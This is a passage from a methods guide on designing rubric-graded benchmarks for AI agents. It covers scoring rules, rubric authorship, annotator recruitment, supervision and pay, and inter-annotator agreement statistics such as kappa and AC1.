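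*Beyond Binary Correctness* (Chandwani and Gupta, 2026) found an advantage for finer scales on LH-Bench, whose tasks include making short teaching videos. A model graded each video on several aspects, first with three levels per aspect and then with five. With five levels, the model and human experts agreed on which of two videos was better, or that they were equal, for 52.0% of pairs, up from 46.5% with three. The model also produced about half as many ties. Scales seem more useful for qualities that come in degrees, such as how well a video explains something, than for facts that are either right or wrong.

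### Turning verdicts into a score

Suppose the rubric for the retreat has ten criteria of equal weight. Wheelchair access is critical, meaning the group can't use a plan without it. The table compares four scoring rules. In the last column, the builder has also made the budget critical, and the plan meets it.

| Scoring rule | Only access fails | Only a minor criterion fails | Only access fails, with two critical criteria |
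|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Gate: zero if a critical criterion fails, otherwise the weighted mean | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| PPT-Eval's penalty rule | 0% | 97% | 50% |
| All or nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The weighted mean gives the same score to a plan the group can't use and a plan with a small flaw. Giving more weight to the critical criterion, access, only partly helps. If access has a weight of 5 and each of the other nine criteria has a weight of 1, a plan that fails only on access still scores 9/14, or 64%. Its score drops to 50% only if access has as much weight as the other nine criteria combined.

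ResearchRubrics (Sharma et al.) calls criteria with a weight of 4 or 5 mandatory, and describes a report that misses a positive one as "fundamentally flawed or incorrect". But in a rubric whose positive weights add up to 80, missing a criterion worth 5 lowers the score by only about 6 points out of 100. The paper does report failures on mandatory and optional criteria separately, so readers can see which kind lowered a score.

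PPT-Eval's rule is a compromise. Where C is the average score on the critical criteria and N is the average on the others:

score = max(0, C − 0.3 × (1 − N))

An attempt can therefore lose at most 30 points for minor faults, and good minor work can't make up for missing the main task. Gandhi and colleagues considered the gate from an earlier benchmark, Mind2Web 2, but found that it often gave useful partial work a zero. In one example, the agent added the requested circle to a diagram but put it in the wrong place and didn't update a second diagram. Their rule gives this attempt some credit.

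That is sensible for measuring progress, but as the last column of the table shows, a plan that meets the budget but excludes the wheelchair user still scores 50%.

The right scoring rule depends on what the builder wants to claim. A weighted mean shows how much of the listed work agents do, given the builder's weights. To show how many deliverables are usable, the builder needs the share that pass the gate. An all-or-nothing rule supports the stronger claim that a deliverable meets every listed requirement, but the pass rate falls as the list grows, as with TravelPlanner.

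The average of gated scores is hard to interpret. An average of 45% could mean that half the plans failed the gate and the rest scored 90%, or that every plan passed and scored 45%. Publishing the share of plans that passed the gate alongside the ungated average is clearer.

PPT-Eval's results show how much the choice between average score and perfect completion can matter. On the hard tasks, an agent that ran Claude Opus 4.5 and edited the files with code scored 61% on average, compared with 88% for people. It completed 30% of those tasks perfectly, compared with 68% for people. The agent was at about 70% of the human level by average score, but below half by perfect completion.

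Gates also increase the effect of grading errors. If a grader wrongly fails a good plan 5% of the time on each of four gates, and the errors are independent, about 19% of good plans will score zero. A rubric should therefore have few gates, and a program should check them where possible.

### Who should write the rubric

Human experts wrote all of the criteria in ResearchRubrics without suggestions from a model. One person wrote each request and its criteria, a second sent them back for revision until satisfied, and a third made the final changes. The experts had strong technical backgrounds and skill in designing tasks, and they chose subjects they knew but didn't necessarily specialize in. The benchmark took more than 2,800 hours of human work, or about 28 hours per request.

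Sharma and colleagues give two reasons for avoiding rubrics drafted by models. People who only check a draft may stay too close to it and miss what it leaves out. And when models write both the reports and the rubric, the rubric may miss the same things the reports miss.

Both reasons are plausible, but the team didn't test them directly. It did have a model rewrite each human criterion as one long sentence, adding detail and anything that seemed to be missing. Agreement between LLM judges and people on pass-or-fail verdicts then fell by 19 to 22 points. The longer criteria may have contained conditions that the human graders had never applied. This is good evidence against letting a model expand finished criteria, but only weak evidence about using a model to write the first draft.

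LH-Bench compares model-written and expert-written rubrics more directly. Three LLM judges graded the logs of 92 runs in which agents turned design files into websites. The judges agreed with each other more when they used a rubric written by experienced front-end engineers (a kappa of 0.60) than when they used one written by a model (0.46).

However, the rubrics differed in more than who wrote them. The model's rubric had eight criteria with general labels from "Inadequate" to "Expert". The engineers' rubric had four, and each level described something visible in the log, such as whether the agent collected the colours and fonts in one file before it wrote the page components. Either difference could explain the gain, which came entirely from the pairs of judges that included Gemini. Claude and GPT agreed at 0.63 with the model's rubric and 0.64 with the engineers'.

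Agreement also varied within the engineers' rubric. It was 0.67 on whether the agent built and previewed the site, but only 0.34 on how well it structured the components. So the kind of criterion seems to matter at least as much as who wrote it.

Judges can also agree with each other and be wrong. On individual runs, their scores matched a human expert's verdicts at a kappa of only 0.06. Some disagreement is expected, because the expert was comparing finished websites while the judges were grading the process. But if process scores track the quality of the websites this poorly, a builder who wants to measure that quality should grade the websites themselves. The engineers' rule about the order of work also violates the condition that any good solution can pass, since an agent could make an excellent website in a different order.

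Gandhi and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 draft a rubric for each PowerPoint task, including the code for the checks. Six people revised the drafts and then reviewed each other's work. More than 81% of the drafts needed changes. In one, the code checked that a slide used the "Three Content" layout but not that the agent had rearranged the text into three columns. Another used a fragile numerical test to detect a light blue background, so the reviewers had a vision model check the slide instead.

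The reviews took about 150 hours, or 75 minutes per task. That is far less than ResearchRubrics took, but editing a slide is also a much smaller task than writing a research report. The reviewers noticed missing checks as well as faulty ones, so people who start from a draft can still notice some of what it lacks. Nobody knows how many omissions they overlooked, and newer models may write better drafts.

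In Wang and colleagues' method, a model drafts criteria, and the person then works with the agent until the result is good enough. After each round, the model updates the criteria based on what the person said, edited or marked as wrong, so people don't have to imagine every requirement in advance. The person can also correct the criteria at any time.

The team used the finished rubrics to grade the agent's first attempts, which people had later revised. Rubrics written by a model alone gave these attempts an average of 98.3% for abstracts and 88.7% for charts. The rubrics from the interaction gave them 82.3% and 66.4%, so they found many more faults. The team's figure of 16.0 to 22.3% more failures caught comes only from this comparison, although the paper's abstract also applies it to rubrics written by humans alone. Compared with those human-written rubrics, the new ones caught about as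 many failures in abstracts and 17.9% more in charts.

Even the comparison with people isn't quite fair. Each participant had written one general list for all 20 tasks, which couldn't include details of a particular chart. The new criteria also came partly from corrections to the attempts being graded, so those attempts were bound to fail some of them. A stronger test would apply the criteria to fresh attempts by a different agent and ask people whether the faults were real. A different agent might also make mistakes that never came up in the original sessions.

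Until someone runs a cleaner comparison, a reasonable procedure is to have people list what they would expect before they see any draft. A model can then suggest additions, point out overlaps and write code for the checks, and people can decide what to keep. This takes less work than writing everything by hand, and it keeps drafts out of the step where they are most likely to limit people's thinking.

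### What the rubric leaves out

The main objection to rubrics is that agents earn credit only for what is on the list. A plan for the retreat could meet all ten criteria and still put the group next to a noisy building site. Mehta and colleagues warn about a related problem, giving partial credit to answers that are confidently wrong. A report can mention every expected topic and still reach a bad conclusion.

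A long list of criteria can also favour long answers. In ResearchRubrics, longer reports tended to score higher for two of the three agents, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.28. Longer reports may contain more useful information, but they also have more chances to mention something on the list. The average report from Gemini's agent had about 7,500 words, which many readers wouldn't finish.

A broad criterion can catch some problems that nobody predicted. PPT-Eval's rubrics compare the presentation before and after the agent's work and subtract credit for unrequested changes, so the rubric writer doesn't have to guess which slide an agent might damage. This works well for editing, where most of the original should stay the same, but there is no equivalent for a plan or report written from scratch.

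To find other omissions, the builder can test the rubric on deliverables of very different quality. Gandhi and colleagues chose 30 tasks and had annotators make two to four versions of the final file for each, ranging from no progress to perfect. The rubric's score fell in the expected range for 100% of the files with no progress and 89% of the perfect ones, but only 44% of those with some progress and 62% of those with significant progress. Overall, the scores put the files in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match.

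The rubrics were therefore good at recognising success and failure but imprecise in between, so small differences in average score don't mean much. Some errors came from the graders rather than the criteria. In one case, the vision model misidentified a farmer emoji as a king and flagged it as an unsuitable symbol for a classless society.

The annotators who made these files had also worked on the rubrics, so they probably included the mistakes they already had in mind. Real agents' work, along with good solutions from people who have never seen the rubric, would be a harder test. The rubric is too narrow if a good solution scores badly, and it is missing something if a poor one scores well.

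The builder should make these revisions before recording any official scores, as Gandhi and colleagues did. Once the ranking is known, any change to the rubric can favor a particular agent, even unintentionally. If a serious fault appears later, the builder can publish a new version and regrade every agent's stored work, passes as well as failures.

Even a well-tested rubric will miss some things, so it helps to have someone judge some of the results, each as a whole, without seeing the rubric or the scores. In LH-Bench, an expert compared 135 pairs of websites without knowing which agent had made them. The expert and the LLM judges both ranked Gemini CLI below Claude Code and Codex. The LLM judges also put Claude Code slightly ahead of Codex, but the expert's choices showed no clear difference between the two.

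One expert can't settle which view is right, but the disagreements show which scores to examine. If the expert rejects a website that scored well, the builder can ask why and add the reason to the next version of the rubric, provided other experts agree it matters.

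## Recruiting, training and supervising the annotators

Annotators write and check a benchmark's tasks and rubrics, and grade deliverables by hand. Even a well-written rubric can produce bad scores if the graders are tired, work outside their field or copy a model's grades.

### Dividing the work

There are five roles, and some of them shouldn't go to the same person.

| Role | Work | What the same person shouldn't also do |
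|---|---|---|
| Task author | Writes the request and collects the files it needs | Review the task |
| Rubric author | Writes the criteria and their weights | Review the rubric, or be the only person to grade with it |
| Reviewer | Looks for faults in the task and rubric before any agent starts | Write either of them |
| Grader | Applies the rubric to deliverables | Work on any of the agents |
| Adjudicator | Settles disagreements between graders | Grade the same deliverable |

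Someone who would use the result can write both the task and its rubric, because they know what the result has to contain. But people who write rubrics have trouble noticing their own unclear criteria, because they remember what they meant. A team of four can cover all the roles if one person writes, a second reviews and later adjudicates, and the other two grade. The four swap roles for the next task.

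*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) has 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Each annotator wrote a task and its rubric and then graded three models' answers, which took 10 to 20 hours per task. Reviewers had to approve each stage, and they marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement. Two other experts in the same field later regraded 1,127 of the 7,347 verdicts. Agreement was very high (a kappa of 0.91), so the final criteria were clear to people who hadn't written them.

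Researchers with a stake in the result should also avoid contact with the annotators. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), the authors wrote the questions and guidelines, but a separate team handled recruitment, quality control and all contact with the 46 annotators. That team could exclude someone only for reasons unrelated to the metrics under study, such as failed attention checks. It excluded one person, and restoring that person's 14 reviews changed the main result only from 72.4% to 72.3%. Publishing this comparison takes little effort and shows that the exclusions didn't produce the finding.

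### Screening and the pilot

*Xpertbench* (2026) screens its experts twice, because a degree shows that someone knows a field but not that they can apply a rubric. The experts first take an exam in their field. They then do a trial annotation under the real instructions, and a senior annotator reviews their work.

The trial is most informative when the builder already knows the right grades. *D2VBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday moral dilemmas, required candidates to grade 50 items and reach a kappa of 0.75 with expert answers. *PLLuM* (2025), a project to build Polish language models, tested annotators on 100 such items before letting them start.

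Much shorter tests are unreliable. *Beyond Fact Retrieval* (2025) admitted annotators who got at least 9 of 10 examples right. Someone with 80% accuracy would pass that test 38% of the time. With 50 items and the same 90% pass mark, they would pass only about 5% of the time.

For an open-ended task, the builder has to create the known answers first, for example by having two experts grade a few deliverables separately and resolve their disagreements. These deliverables should include borderline work and at least one polished plan with invented prices. If several good candidates get the same item wrong, the known answer may be wrong, so the builder should ask for their reasons before rejecting them.

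### The handbook

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ARISE-RL*, describe the handbook they gave to six experts who wrote rubrics for 500 travel requests and 100 research questions. Its five parts cover:

- the background to the tasks and what the agent should do for each request
- how to write a criterion, including an explicit condition for passing
- the grading scale, with worked examples
- the format for criteria about which tools the agent should use
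- the purpose of the research, the annotators' privacy and their right to withdraw

The worked examples are probably the most useful part for graders, especially when they cover cases where two sensible people might disagree. A handbook for the retreat near Lyon could include these:

| Case | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The venue's website describes the meeting room as accessible but doesn't mention the bedrooms | Fail on access | The criterion covers both |
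| A train in the plan has since disappeared from the timetable | Pass | The page saved when the agent finished lists the train |
| The costs add up to €8,950 but leave out a €180 coach | Fail on budget only | The true total is €9,130, and one mistake should cost points once |

No handbook covers every case, so graders should send new kinds of cases to a coordinator, who tells all the graders the answer and adds it to the next version of the handbook. Otherwise each grader may invent a different rule.

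### Organising dozens of experts

*OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026) simulated offices staffed by language models and turned the work that arose there into a benchmark of 406 tasks. A model drafted the rubrics. While the benchmark was being built, 71 experts reviewed 1,051 candidate tasks and 32,274 criteria.

The team matched experts to tasks by speciality, work experience and familiarity with the file types involved. Each expert judged the task and the rubric separately, gave reasons, and rated the importance of the criteria. When experts lacked the knowledge or evidence to judge something, they recorded that, and the team didn't count it as approval. A separate review followed, and every proposed edit stayed linked to its task and criterion.

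The experts recommended 3,842 changes (edits, removals, merges or splits), about 12 for every 100 criteria. That is far below the 41.4% in ProfBench, where people wrote the criteria. The model's drafts may have been better, or the experts may have accepted them too easily, since there were about 455 criteria per expert. A builder can distinguish these explanations by planting known faults in the drafts and counting how many the reviewers find.

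Wei and colleagues kept records, so they can report that 12 of the final 406 tasks have no linked human review. They also changed some tasks and rubrics after the expert review without another round of review, so the experts may not have seen the final wording.

HealthBench, which tests medical conversations rather than agents, is a precedent for organising even more people. It has 5,000 conversations and involved 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Its rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, or about 185 per physician. With that many people, a coordinator can't settle every question in conversation, so written rules and records matter more. Using many experts also limits the influence of any one person's taste. ProfBench, on a smaller scale, limited this influence by allowing each person to write at most five tasks.

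### Grading, checking and recording

Before grading starts, the coordinator should remove anything from the deliverables that identifies the agent, such as any mention of its name in a code repository's commit messages, comments and logs. Graders should work separately and see the different agents' deliverables mixed together in random order. If a grader marked all of one agent's plans on Monday and all of another's on Friday, a change in the grader's strictness would look like a difference between the agents.

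A reviewer can then regrade a random tenth of the work without seeing the first grade. When two grades conflict, the adjudicator should write down the reason for the decision, which can become a new worked case. The original grades must stay in the records, because nobody can calculate agreement from the settled grades.

If annotators disagreed because of how a criterion was worded, the builder has to know which work to regrade after correcting the wording. The change log should therefore record the old and new text, the date, the reason for the change, who made it and which grades used each version.

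### A budget for a small benchmark

Grading time varies widely between tasks. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers judge legal documents, and scoring with a rubric took a median of 4.7 minutes. The PaperBench team assumed that grading one attempt to reproduce a paper would take 12 hours. A builder should time the pilot before setting a budget.

Suppose a travel-planning benchmark compares three agents on 30 tasks. Each agent attempts each task twice, and two graders score each attempt. Grading a plan took 20 minutes in the pilot, and the builder expects a quarter of the plans to need adjudication.

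| Work | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tasks and rubrics | 30 × 8 hours | 240 |
| Reviewing them | 30 × 2 hours | 60 |
| Training and pilot | 6 people × 5 hours | 30 |
| Grading | 30 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 20 minutes | 120 |
| Adjudication | 45 plans × 20 minutes | 15 |
| Total | | 465 |

At $50 an hour this costs $23,250, not counting the coordinator, the software or the agents. The hourly rate depends on the profession. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* paid science graduates and others with a relevant degree $35, while Yang and colleagues valued most of their lawyers' time at $125.

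The first place to look for savings is in work that a program can do. If a script checked the arithmetic and dates and cut grading to 12 minutes per plan, it would save 48 hours of grading and probably make fewer mistakes than people. Somebody would still have to write and test the script.

The effect of other cuts depends on how much scores vary between tasks (T), between attempts at the same task (A) and between graders of the same attempt (G). With t tasks, a attempts per task and g graders per attempt, the uncertainty in an agent's average score, known as the standard error, is roughly:

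standard error = √(T²/t + A²/(t × a) + G²/(t × a × g))

The table assumes standard deviations of 20, 15 and 10 points for T, A and G.

| Cut | Hours saved | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.2 |
| Second grader for only a third of the plans | 50 | 4.3 |
| One attempt at each task instead of two | 68 | 4.7 |
| 15 tasks instead of 30 | 218 | 6.0 |
| No review, training or pilot | 90 | 4.2 |

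Reducing the second grading harms the result least. The builder can still use the remaining double grades to measure agreement and find unclear criteria. When comparing agents on the same tasks, differences between tasks largely cancel out, so attempts and graders matter more. Even then, reducing the second grading increases the uncertainty by about 6%, compared with 41% for dropping the second attempt.

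Skipping the review and pilot is the most harmful cut, even though it doesn't change the standard error. The standard error formula covers only random variation, so it can't be used to detect a rubric that measures the wrong thing. It also assumes that graders' errors are independent. If one grader is always lenient, the builder needs to give that person an equal share of each agent's work.

### Fatigue and drift

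An overall agreement figure can hide a decline in annotation quality over a long project. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) examines the work of three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The students' agreement (kappa) fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh, but was 0.76 overall. Two of the students also gave the same label several times in a row more often as the project went on, which can be a sign of inattention.

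The length of the tweets explained almost none of the decline. Agreement was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of each other, and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that coursework spread the later batches over more days. But agreement of 0.98 could also mean that the students were discussing their answers, even though the software hid each person's labels from the others. The study can't separate these explanations.

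Attention checks don't catch every decline in an annotator's work. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) looks at people who each labelled 200 images with 10 attention checks mixed in. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images, then got much worse, and passed only six checks. Another passed eight, but got worse in the second half before partly recovering. The researchers picked these people because they showed drift, so the examples don't show how common drift is.

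Hidden repeats test consistency more directly. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled phrasing in research papers, including whether it annoyed them. Each saw 80 items twice without being told. The first gave the same label both times on 61 items, and the second on 67. The second annotator also called more items annoying in a batch labelled on a later day, though the rate was steady within each batch. Items appeared in random order, so this drift affected the overall rate more than comparisons between groups of papers.

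Benchmark builders can copy the repeats and the random order, limit the length of grading sessions, and calculate agreement for each batch. If agreement drops, the graders can discuss some recent cases before they continue.

### Copying a model's draft

Showing annotators a model's answer can greatly change the answers they give. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labelled themes in quotations from community discussions. Five people labelled each quotation. Some crowdworkers saw labels suggested by GPT-4, while others saw no suggestions.

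Without suggestions, the majority of annotators chose 40% of GPT-4's labels. When GPT-4's labels were shown as suggestions, the majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how they appeared on screen. Telling annotators that the labels came from an AI didn't prevent this increase. The suggestions saved no time, but annotators who saw them felt more confident.

Showing annotators an LLM's suggestions would seriously distort a test of that LLM as a judge. Schroeder and colleagues compared the same GPT-4 labels with labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions and from people who had not. GPT-4's F1 score, which measures how well two sets of labels match, was 0.79 out of 1 against the assisted labels and 0.47 against the unassisted ones.

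The experiment didn't test experts, and experts checking facts may be harder to influence than crowdworkers on a subjective task. Some of the changes may also have been corrections. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) uses a reasonable compromise, showing annotators the model's answer only after they give their own. They can then notice something they missed, and their first answer remains available for testing the judge.

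### Undisclosed use of AI

Annotators may also consult a model without saying so. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-generated responses. That figure doesn't show how many workers use AI, because some researchers may not have looked for it and others may have mistaken workers' own writing for AI output.

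The most common warning signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast answers, each reported by 28 of the 44. Some had noticed very similar answers from different workers. None of these signs is proof of AI use, and skilled prompting can hide most of them. Even so, 17 of the 44 had rejected submissions. Nine of the survey's respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of it, which the instructions didn't forbid.

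Language model use is even harder to detect in pass-or-fail grades, because they have no writing style. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) scores workers on how much information their answers contain beyond what a language model could supply. A simpler method is to include some deliverables known to be misgraded by the models that graders are likely to use. A grader who repeats several of those mistakes deserves a closer look.

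Graders should know the rules on AI use from the start. ProfBench banned language models at every stage and asked for a short justification of each verdict. A builder could also ask graders to cite the page or line that settles a criterion. Citations don't stop graders from using AI, but they make unsupported verdicts easier to find. If a grader is suspected of using AI, discussing two or three of their grades with them is fairer than withholding pay because of their writing style.

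### Work outside an expert's field

An expert in language models may not be able to judge a robotics paper, and a travel agent who books beach holidays may know little about wheelchair access. Two signs that an annotator lacks the expertise for a task are vague reasons for their scores, and agreement with other annotators that is normal on presentation but poor on technical criteria.

Yang and colleagues let lawyers skip tasks outside their expertise. In OfficeTown, reviewers said they were familiar or very familiar with the work in 98.9% of 1,011 assessments. The remaining 11 or so are too few to show how much low familiarity affects quality. People may also overstate what they know, so annotators should be able to answer "I can't judge this" without penalty.

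### Pay that rewards haste

Paying annotators per item gives them a reason to hurry. *Beyond Fact Retrieval* paid $5 for 40 samples, which it estimated would take up to half an hour, or about $10 an hour. Someone who spent 20 seconds on each sample would earn $22.50 an hour. The students who wrote TravelPlanner's reference plans earned about $4 an hour on the same basis.

Neither project measured whether this lowered quality, and speed alone is weak evidence of carelessness. In the Setswana study, the students more than doubled their pace, but agreement was no lower on tweets they labelled quickly. Hourly pay is safer for difficult grading, though it can reward slowness. The builder can use the pilot to set an expected time and ask annotators who are much faster or slower about the difference. Hidden repeats and regraded samples are better evidence of whether someone is rushing.

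### What annotators are owed

Fair pay should meet the legal minimum and reflect the skill involved. *SafeTutors* (2026) paid undergraduates $5 an hour, crowdworkers $10 and doctoral students $15. The undergraduates' rate was above the local minimum wage but would be illegal in many countries. ProfBench often paid more per hour than a full-time job in the same profession, which helped it attract good people. The budget should also cover the time annotators spend on training, qualification tests and requested revisions.

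Annotators should know what they are agreeing to before they start. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), for example, told its annotators about the content, workload, pay and research use in advance. If a company may use the grades to train models, the consent form should mention that, since the models could compete with the annotators for work. The form should also state what the builder will publish and the deadline for withdrawing a contribution.

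Unpaid work needs extra care. Eleven of the lawyers in JudgmentBench contributed through their firms' pro bono programmes. ARISE-RL's six experts were colleagues who received no extra pay and could withdraw at any time, but it can be hard to refuse a colleague, especially a senior one. It helps if someone outside the project handles consent and doesn't tell its leaders who declined.

Annotators should get credit that matches their contribution. Someone who spends weeks designing tasks and rubrics has done part of the research and may deserve authorship. Graders can at least be offered a named acknowledgement, though some will prefer to stay anonymous, particularly if they have given low marks to the work of a company that might hire them.

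## Measuring how far annotators agree

When two graders mark the same deliverables separately, the builder can count how often their grades match. If they rarely match, the scores depend on who graded. Frequent matches are harder to interpret, because graders can agree by luck or by making the same mistake.

### From raw agreement to kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two graders give the same grade. Two graders guessing at random would agree about half the time on pass/fail criteria and about a third of the time with three possible grades. Raw agreement figures from different benchmarks therefore aren't comparable.

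Cohen's *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960) introduced kappa to correct for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa divides how much graders agreed beyond chance by the most they could have agreed beyond chance. The agreement expected by chance depends on how often each grader uses each grade. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give an example in which two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information, and agree on 70. One labels 30 utterances as statements and the other labels 40. Expected agreement is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or 0.35.

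When a paper gives raw agreement and kappa, a reader can work out the expected agreement:

expected agreement = (observed agreement − kappa) / (1 − kappa)

The table does this for two benchmarks. RuVerBench, from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, has 2,458 pass-or-fail grades, each on a single criterion, for research reports and coding runs. In TripScore, travel experts chose between two plans or rejected both.

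| Benchmark | Raw agreement | Kappa | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| RuVerBench | 90.4% | 0.808 | 0.50 |
| TripScore | 71.69% | 0.542 | 0.38 |

RuVerBench's 0.50 is the agreement two graders would reach by chance if they each passed about half the criteria. But that pass rate combines two kinds of task, and in the final labels 83% of the coding criteria pass while only 39% of the research criteria do. If raw agreement were 90.4% in both groups, kappa would be about 0.80 for research and 0.66 for coding. It is therefore better to calculate kappa separately for each kind of task.

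Many papers describe kappa values in words using Landis and Koch's scale, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that these bands were arbitrary. A kappa of 0.6 may be enough for ranking agents over hundreds of tasks but far too low for deciding whether one agent passed.

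### Choosing a coefficient

Cohen's kappa suits two graders who both grade every item. With three or more grades per item, the usual choice is Fleiss's kappa, published in 1971. It takes the share of matching pairs of grades on each item, averages those shares, and estimates chance agreement from all the grades combined. The graders can differ from item to item.

Fleiss's kappa suits TripScore because three experts from a pool of 203 judged each pair of plans. Qu and colleagues report a Fleiss's kappa of 0.504, slightly below their Cohen's kappa. All three experts agreed on 59.0% of pairs. Given the average pairwise agreement of 71.69%, they must have split two to one on about 38% of pairs and given three different answers on about 3%.

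Krippendorff's alpha is useful when grades have an order or some are missing. It compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Weighted coefficients let the builder choose how much each disagreement counts. On a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1, squaring the differences makes a disagreement between 0 and 1 count four times as much as one between 0 and 0.5, whereas ordinary kappa counts both equally. Artstein and Poesio favour weighted coefficients for many annotation tasks, but warn that the resulting values are even harder to interpret.

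### When almost everything passes

Kappa can be very low when raw agreement is high. Suppose two graders each pass 95 of 100 criteria but disagree on 10. They agree on 90%, while chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05.

Gwet proposed a coefficient called AC1 for such cases in *Computing inter‐rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008). Gwet reasoned that graders guess on only some items and are certain about the rest. AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but calculates expected agreement as 2p(1 − p), where p is the average pass rate. Here expected agreement is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or 0.89.

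Neither number explains what happened, but the counts do. The table compares these graders with a second pair who also pass 95 criteria each.

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 90 | 94 |
| Only one passes | 10 | 2 |
| Both fail | 0 | 4 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 98% |
| Kappa | −0.05 | 0.79 |
| AC1 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Agreement on passes | 95% | 99% |
| Agreement on failures | 0% | 80% |

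The two annotators in the first pair never give the same criterion a fail, so their agreement is as low as it could be given how many criteria each of them marks as failed. You can't see this from an AC1 of 0.89, but kappa clearly shows the difference between the two pairs.

Vach and Gerke (2023) make this objection with a similar example in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, and also show that AC1 can be close to 1 when the two graders' decisions are unrelated. Two people who each passed 95% of criteria at random would have an AC1 of about 0.90. AC1 treats lopsided grades as a sign that graders rarely guessed, but careless graders who pass nearly everything also produce lopsided grades. For the same reason, the verbal labels for kappa shouldn't be applied to AC1.

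In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) conclude that AC1 might always be a better choice than kappa. They had three people classify 57 clinical trials, including by whether each trial randomised individuals or whole communities. The three agreed unanimously on 84.2% of trials, but kappa was only 0.042, while AC1 was 0.881.

Their own counts, however, suggest that the low kappa was a useful warning. One evaluator never used the "community" category. The other two used it 4 and 6 times, and the 84.2% figure implies that they chose the same trial only once. The group was good at recognising the common kind of trial but barely agreed on the rare kind.

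The best evidence against kappa comes from an experiment with known answers. In *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) had more than 300 people judge which of several bars was longest. They combined the judgements into 384 sets, estimated how much of the agreement came from guessing, and treated the rest as genuine. Raw agreement predicted genuine agreement best (r² = 0.84), followed by AC1 (0.72). Kappa did much worse (0.31), and even in sets with balanced answers it averaged 0.37 when genuine agreement was 0.55.

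Zhao and colleagues argue that kappa overcorrects for chance agreement because it assumes that people guess whenever they can, when they mostly guess on hard items. That is plausible, but their participants judged bars, which is much simpler than grading a research report. They also measured the overall share of genuine agreement, while a benchmark builder often needs to know whether graders can recognise a rare failure.

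Kappa can't be calculated when raters give every observation the same rating, because expected agreement is then 1 and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Eight raters tested a hospital checklist in *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, and this happened on five items, where their ratings were identical for all 20 observations. A rubric criterion that every agent passes has the same problem.

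When nearly everything passes, a builder should publish the counts as well as any coefficient. It is also easy to calculate agreement separately for passes and failures. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, trace this approach to Cicchetti and Feinstein. Agreement on failures is twice the number of items that both graders fail, divided by the total number of fail grades they give. For the first pair above, that is 0 / 10.

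Five failures per grader are too few to estimate agreement precisely. The builder can have both graders mark extra deliverables that are likely to fail, including some with planted faults. Adding these changes the pass rate, so the paper should report agreement on them separately from agreement on ordinary work.

### Single criteria and whole deliverables

Graders can agree on most criteria and still disagree about whether a deliverable passes. Suppose a plan meets all ten criteria, but each grader wrongly fails any given criterion 5% of the time. Two such graders agree on 90.5% of individual criteria. Under an all-or-nothing rule, however, each passes the plan only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), so they agree on the verdict about 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from coin tosses.

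An average score is less sensitive to mistakes, because one wrong verdict moves it by only ten points. Benchmark builders should therefore measure agreement on the result they publish. If they report how many plans pass, they should measure agreement on whether each plan passes, even if they also report agreement on criteria.

Overall judgements also involve trade-offs, such as price against travel time, which probably explains some of the gap between TripScore's 72% and RuVerBench's 90%. The selection of items also widened the gap, because RuVerBench removed subjective criteria before grading, whereas TripScore's experts had mostly matters of judgement left to assess after its feasibility check.

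### Finding out why graders disagree

A disagreement can come from a grader's mistake, an unclear criterion or a difference of professional opinion. To tell these causes apart, the builder can ask both graders for their reasons and then show each one the other's evidence.

| What happens | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One grader says, "I missed the coach fare on page two" | Mistake | Correct the grade, and look for similar errors by the same person |
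| One grader thinks "arrives in good time" means 15 minutes early, and the other thinks it means an hour | Unclear criterion | Rewrite it and regrade every deliverable it affected |
| Both accept the facts and the wording, but one thinks a quieter venue is worth the longer journey | Difference of opinion | Record both views, or state in the request which matters more |

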